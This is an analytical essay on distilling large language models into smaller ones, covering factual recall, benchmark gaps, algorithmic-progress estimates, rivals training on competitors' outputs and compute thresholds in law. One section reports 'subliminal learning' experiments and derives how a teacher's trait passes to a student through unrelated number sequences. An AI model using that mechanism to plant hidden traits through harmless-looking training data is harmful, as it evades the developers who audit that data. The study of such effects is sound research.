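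This result needed checking because AI agents did much of the work on the paper and its first version had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong and that the scoring did not match its description. Correcting both cut Li's size estimates for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so those estimates are unreliable. But the lack of progress at a fixed size held in every check they ran. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. The SimpleQA result is weaker because it covers only ten models and the test's scores are noisy, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which introduces a corrected version.

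*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar relationship between size and recall in 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's Llama models recalled more than expected for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled less. Google distilled all of Gemma 3 and Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models, so distillation has evidently not overcome the limit that size puts on recall. The families also trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation damages recall.

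A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures the two separately. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85 per cent of the facts tested, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent. They still failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering directly, but only 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first. Reasoning therefore helps a large model recall many of the facts it has stored, but it can't supply the facts that a small model never stored.

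Commercial models show a similar gap. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions about law, health, software and other professional subjects. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 per cent correctly, while its larger but older Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 per cent. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68 per cent by November 2026, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

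### From copied style to copied methods

Early attempts at output distillation seemed to show that reasoning would not transfer either. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this training improved the models' style and their ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's often missed these weaknesses, because the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which makes errors hard to notice without checking.

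The paper concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. It also argued that a developer with a base model as good as a rival's could cheaply copy the rival's behaviour.

Students trained on checked reasoning have since done much better. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition with numerical answers, so better style could not explain the score. Its training text showed how to reach each answer, and DeepSeek had filtered out wrong solutions. The student also started from a much stronger base model than developers had in 2023. DeepSeek's results don't separate the effects of the training text and the base model, though the difference between its Qwen and Llama students suggests that the 2023 paper was right about base models.

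The paper's finding about facts has held up better than its finding about problem solving. An obscure fact might appear only once or twice in DeepSeek's examples, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to each fact to reach half of their full storage capacity. Fine-tuning of this kind is therefore a poor way to teach a model thousands of new facts.

### Familiar tests and harder work

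Some small models now score nearly as high as large ones on composite tests. Willison reported in August 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

The index gives little weight to factual recall, the ability that depends most on size. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10 per cent of the total in the version current in November 2026. By Li's formula, a 27-billion-parameter model should trail those two models by 23 to 29 points in factual recall. A gap of that size on AA-Omniscience would lower its index score by less than 3 points, which slightly better programming could make up. This is only an illustration, because the August scores come from an earlier version of the index with its own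 weightings.

People's preferences can also hide a gap. Epoch AI reports that voters who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. It regards GPT-5-mini as a distilled version of GPT-5 and, based on the mini model's speed, thinks it plausibly has several times fewer parameters.

The models could differ widely in capability even though voters prefer GPT-5 only 56 per cent of the time. If both answers are good enough on 80 per cent of prompts that voters choose at random, GPT-5 must win 80 per cent of the remaining votes to reach 56 per cent overall. Voters may also overlook errors, as the crowd workers did in 2023. Epoch AI itself calls the figure a bit optimistic, because the mini models do much worse on some other tests, often those that need a lot of knowledge.

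Harder tests can widen the gap between models from the same source, as AIME did for DeepSeek's smallest student. Gemma 4 E2B beats Gemma 3 27B in mathematics but trails it on multi-step customer-service tasks. With thinking switched off, it also trails on translation into Kalamang, a task its training can have done little to prepare it for.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a small model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a large one 99.8 per cent, the small model completes a ten-step task in 90 per cent of attempts and the large one in 98 per cent. On a 200-step task, the figures are 13 and 67 per cent. A test with short problems would therefore hardly distinguish the two models. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so actual gaps on long tasks may be smaller.

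Epoch AI also suspects that developers are more likely to tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities, and it roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold when a model has to do well across many subjects. VibeThinker-3B matched a far larger model on AIME, but AIME covers only one kind of problem. A better test of breadth would give the same long, unfamiliar tasks to one company's teacher, its student, and a model of the student's size trained without the teacher. The third model is needed to tell whether the student's weaknesses come from its size or from distillation.

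### Errors and habits that pass to the student

A student can also pick up things from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. When two models from different companies both answered wrongly, their answers matched about 2 per cent of the time on average. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models 36 to 50 per cent of the time. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on text from several models. Such comparisons are only suggestive, because they often use a few dozen questions or fewer and the models could have learned some of the same mistakes from the web.

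Errors of this kind are at least visible in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version of their experiment in which they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, and some replies included cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

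The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with parameters θ₀, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

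ηJᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student started from a different model, the teacher's δ would have no particular meaning for the student's parameters. The calculation covers one small step with access to the teacher's full outputs. It shows how a trait could pass through unrelated data, but not how strongly it would do so in ordinary fine-tuning on text.

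The 2026 paper's title disputes how general the effect is. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. If the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it may not appear in student models when developers train every parameter. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation on the GPT models.

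Ordinary distillation from a large model into a small one rarely meets the matching condition, because the two models have different sizes and starting parameters. Xiaomi's merger of specialist models for MiMo-V2-Flash does meet it, because the teachers and student shared a starting model. Developers who merge models this way have more reason to test the student for unwanted traits, even when the training text looks harmless.

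### What search can replace

A model with a search tool can look up facts that it never stored, as Karpathy intends his small "cognitive core" to do. To use search well, the model has to recognise when it lacks an answer, which depends less on size than recall does. Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were confident. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 62 per cent. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting gave more than twice as many correct answers, but it answered about 49 per cent wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 12 per cent. Haiku would therefore have had reason to search far more often, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like it may suit work with tools.

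The model also has to know what to search for. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. Practice helps, but Qwen3.5-0.8B still missed about two thirds of its questions after reinforcement learning with a search tool.

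Search also takes extra time and tokens, and it doesn't work on a phone without a connection. It works best when the question points to the missing fact, such as the date of a court ruling, and helps much less when the model would need the missing fact to know that it should search. For example, a model asked to repair a slow program has no reason to look up a known flaw in one of the program's libraries if it never learned that such libraries have flaws like that.

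## What this means for scaling laws and for measures of progress

Gemma 4 E2B's rough match with Gemma 3 27B doesn't contradict the scaling law, because a newer recipe changes the constants in the formula. The formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 shows how large that change has to be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists its constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using these constants, a model with 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens reaches a loss of 1.89. A model with 2.3 billion parameters can get no lower than about 1.96, however much text its developer uses.

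With the 2022 recipe and text, the small model could never have caught up. But if a newer recipe made both penalties in the formula 43 per cent smaller, the small model would reach 1.89 on the same 14 trillion tokens. Distillation can contribute to this improvement by changing the data and sometimes also the target the model learns to match.

With the same improved recipe, the 27-billion-parameter model would reach about 1.80 and still be better than the small one. To refute the law, a developer would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and find that performance stopped improving with size. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models don't show this. They were all trained on the same examples from R1, and each larger one scored higher.

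### Catching up and moving the frontier

Researchers often measure improvements in training methods by how much they reduce the compute needed. If a new method matches an older method's score with a third of the compute, the gain is 3×. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two kinds of progress measured this way. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after some model first achieves it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods improve the best models, for a given growth in compute.

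Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure how much newer methods have improved frontier models, researchers need to know how well an old method would have done with today's compute. Nobody has trained a model that way, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones.

Distillation can help followers catch up faster without advancing the frontier. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Distillation might reproduce most of its abilities with 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI points out that using 10²⁵ FLOP to distill it would not produce a model more capable than the original. Followers also benefit from knowing that an ability is possible, and sometimes from knowing how the leader achieved it.

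*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much of a model's MMLU-Pro score came from its training compute, its release date, its developer and factors specific to that model, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used for the best models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold.

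Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score (15 per cent, after correcting for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, it fell by a factor of about 8,000.

The study probably overstates the growth in frontier compute, because the best model in the first part of its data is Llama 2 70B. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and took far more compute. The study also counts only the compute used to train each model itself. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the techniques that can make one developer more efficient than another. The study estimates that Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models had written, so some of its apparent efficiency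 probably comes from compute that OpenAI used.

### How fast the compute for an old ability falls

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the distillation that developers do in post-training.

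Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025, including post-trained ones. For a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, he picked out each model that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. It fell about 17-fold a year at a score of 30, almost 30,000-fold at 45, and about twofold at 50. The median over all levels is 16-fold a year. A mean of the logarithms, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

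Such a wide spread is a reason to doubt the method. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, using a huge amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less. Scher concedes that nobody had improved algorithms tenfold in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted figure fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His method also counts newer models' lower training compute as a saving, even though they partly make up for it by reasoning at length when they run.

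Ho and another group of colleagues tried to keep distillation out of their 2025 estimate of catch-up progress, which was sixfold a year. They excluded models they knew were distilled, because the training compute of such models leaves out the compute used for their teachers. Including those models gave similar results. This could mean that distillation contributes little to catch-up progress, but developers often don't disclose whether a model had a teacher, so the sample that excluded known distilled models probably still contained others.

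Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was tenfold a year, counting all training compute, though he said his estimate might change from day to day. He did not specify whether it includes distilled models.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | not taken into account |
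| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | recent models | 6× | 2–50× | dropped where known |
| Scher, measured | 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | | included |
| Scher, overall judgement | last two years and the next | 20× | 2–200× | included |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | at the time of writing | 10× | 2–50× | not specified |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals in the first two rows and 80 per cent intervals in the last two. The ranges overlap so much that the estimates don't really contradict one another.

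DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher also predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about a twentieth of that compute. The year is over, but Artificial Analysis has made its index so much harder that GPT-6 Astra scored only 61 on a newer version. Checking the prediction would require running new models on the old tests.

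### What changes when the teacher counts

None of these estimates adds the teacher's compute to the student's, and doing so could change them a lot. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is the first to reach some ability, and a year later its student reaches it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. By Scher's method, this is a 20-fold gain. If the teacher's compute is divided among ten such students, each student's total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is less than sevenfold, while with only one student there is no gain.

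Scher checked his result by comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, performed better and took about a tenth of the compute. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is one of the six models that Alibaba distilled from its larger Qwen3 models. One of the two possible teachers, Qwen3-235B-A22B, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain by the 6N rule. Counting all of that compute toward the one student would reduce the tenfold difference to less than twofold.

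Counting all of the teacher's training against this one student would be too harsh, because the teacher had other students and was itself a product. Better pretraining also seems to account for most of the saving in this pair, and distillation for the rest. Scher found that the two models were already very close before post-training, when Alibaba had not yet distilled the smaller one, though its pretraining text included synthetic data.

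Scher argues that estimates of catch-up progress should include distilled models, since developers will use existing models to train new ones whether or not researchers count them. Including them is reasonable for predicting how soon an ability will become cheap, provided developers still have access to good teacher models. But finding out whether small models could have improved without large ones requires an estimate that excludes all distilled models and all models trained on text that larger models generated.

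One comparison comes close to this. Karpathy's nanochat, a small public training program that uses no teacher model, matches GPT-2 on the CORE tests for $73. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Catch-up progress therefore continues without distillation, at least at this very low level of ability, but more slowly than most estimates in the table. Even nanochat relied partly on a larger model, because it trained on FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues filtered using Llama 3's ratings.

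### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should need about a millionth of the compute for the same performance, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data could account for some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues propose that a few changes in method also became more valuable as training runs grew.

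They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They trained many small models of both kinds on C4, the largest with 29 million parameters. To reach the same loss as a modern transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

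Their fitted curves show how the gap grows. With C for training compute and 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, the curves are

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives the transformer an advantage proportional to C^0.39, where C is its compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

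The other important change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the savings from the scaling law, without new training runs. By their formula, the two rules perform almost equally at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the newer rule saves a factor of 1.9 in compute at 10²¹ FLOP and a factor of 7 at 10²³.

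For the largest training runs of 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes 846×, and the correction by Hoffmann's team contributes almost 10×. The other changes they examined contribute about 2.5× combined. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest changes account for 91 per cent of the gain.

If this is right, a large part of measured progress came from applying more compute to methods researchers already had. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, the usual calculation would still have shown algorithms improving every year. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer improves by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage stays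 at a factor of two.

The numbers are much less certain than their precision suggests. As Epoch AI notes, the experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result for a run of 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. In the November 2026 revision of the paper, the main text gives a total gain of 6,930× by 2023, while the sensitivity analysis starts from 3,360×. If the curves must still fit the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent moves the 3,360× figure to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×. Without that restriction, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. Gundlach and colleagues also tuned their LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

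The general finding is more secure than the totals, since the gap widened within the range they tested. It supports a second reason, besides the need for teachers, why scale might have to come first. Researchers limited to small training runs can overlook compute-dependent methods. The correction to Kaplan's rule is the best example, because the rule's error made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP and nobody would have noticed it.

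But these methods require large training runs rather than large models. Training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took enough compute to benefit from either change. Hoffmann's correction even favoured smaller models, because developers following Kaplan's rule had made their models too large for the amount of text they had.

Scale-dependent methods also can't explain all progress. Ho observes in the same Epoch AI article that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause. If larger models wrote or selected much of that data, the improvement still depended partly on those models.

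### Why running costs keep falling

The cost of running a model of a given quality has also dropped. In "Price of Progress", another 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. The drop was about threefold a year when they compared only open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason. As the best models improve, the small models trained from them improve too, and reach a quality that used to require a bigger model.

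Byrnes wrote the essay quickly, calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the topic, and does not measure distillation's share. He argues mostly by elimination. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and Hoffmann's correction, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. Gains from using a chip more fully are limited, since no program can use more than 100 per cent of it. That leaves data, including text from larger models, as the obvious candidate for a gain that continues year after year.

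Critics have objected that the invention of distillation should give small models only a one-time boost. The first distilled models are much better than small models trained without a teacher, but later ones improve only as fast as the large models do. Google's Gemini 3 Flash presumably improves on Gemini 2.5 Flash by about as much as 3 Pro improves on 2.5 Pro, so distillation adds nothing after the initial gain.

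Byrnes answers this by holding the student's size fixed. A 50-billion-parameter student distilled from Claude Opus 4.5 should be better than one of the same size distilled from an older Opus model. A developer with the newer teacher could therefore get the same test score from a smaller student, perhaps one with 40 billion parameters instead of 100 billion. The cost of reaching that score falls again each time the teacher improves.

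A simple model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each point the teacher gains on some test adds a points to the student's score, and each tenfold increase in the student's size adds b points. If the teacher gains s points a year, the size a student needs for a fixed score shrinks each year by a factor of

10^(a × s/b)

With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 10 and s = 10, the size falls 3.2-fold a year. The distillation method stays the same throughout, as the critics say, but the saving recurs, as Byrnes says. The saving comes from s, the improvement in the teacher. Distillation passes frontier progress on to small models but does not create any.

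In this model, the argument could fail when a is close to zero or negative. This can happen when the teacher is far ahead of the student, because of the capacity gap. The value of a also varies between abilities. Li's results on factual questions imply that it is close to zero for obscure facts, since models of a fixed size have barely improved on them while frontier models have improved greatly. The gain that Byrnes describes can recur for reasoning and programming, but not for knowledge.

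### What would happen if the frontier stalled

Byrnes's explanation could be tested if developers stopped producing better large models. If it is right, small models would improve for a while as developers made fuller use of the existing teachers, and then stall. At that point s would fall to zero, and the size needed for a given score would stop shrinking.

In the basic version of Pilz, Heim and Brown's analysis, followers learn nothing from the leader's model, and small models would instead keep improving for as long as research continued. If large models stopped improving for a long time while small ones kept gaining on difficult, varied tasks, that would be strong evidence that small models don't need ever-better teachers.

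Whether this test works depends on why the frontier stalls. If developers ran out of good data or new ideas, progress would slow for models of every size, whether or not the small ones depended on the large ones. The test would be clearest if developers stopped building larger models, for example because of cost or regulation, but kept working on data and methods.

Nothing like that had happened by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. So far, small and large models have improved together, which fits both Byrnes's explanation and that of Pilz and colleagues.

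### Rivals with less compute

Companies with little compute provide a partial test of whether distillation can make up for having less of it, because they have good reason to learn from other companies' stronger models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If distillation could overcome a tenfold disadvantage, such companies should be able to match the leaders.

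Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a company's effective compute gap with the leader severalfold but does not close it. The evidence depends heavily on the tests used, as with the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In a broader comparison, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training also included improvements other than distillation, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute performs like one with two fifths of it.

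Other ways of catching up also help the leaders. Researchers change jobs in both directions, and large companies read the papers that small ones publish. Even if a company could copy a new method the day it was released, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time. A company that relies on a rival's models also can't learn from those the rival keeps private. It still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning if it wants a model that reasons well in many settings.

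In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, compared with the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks this much text could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the size of the effect is an outside estimate. If the accusation is correct, the companies' models were made with the help of another model, but that does not show how good they would have been without Claude's text. Lambert has also argued that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have kept up.

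On Epoch AI's index, open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant amount of time. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, so the two comparisons overlap. One would expect a constant lag if followers learned mainly from the leaders' models, since they would then advance at the leaders' pace. One would also expect it if both groups increased their compute and improved their methods at similar rates. Epoch AI favors the second explanation for the Chinese companies and suspects that the overall difference in compute has not changed much.

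The two explanations may soon be easier to tell apart, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies will find hard to match under export controls on chips. If the difference in compute grows and the lag doesn't, it becomes more likely that the followers keep up by learning from the leaders' models. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may already be widening.

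### Rules based on training compute

Laws that use training compute to identify powerful models raise the same question of what to count. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Act's preamble includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in this total, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

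Leaving out the teacher's training compute makes a large difference. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter student, training the teacher took more than 30 times as much compute as running it and training the student combined. A student could therefore have many of the abilities of a teacher well above the compute threshold and still fall far below the threshold. But if every student's total included its teacher's training compute, a tiny model that learned one harmless skill from a frontier model would count as a frontier model. A compute threshold is therefore better at identifying the first model to reach an ability than at identifying the small models that acquire it later.
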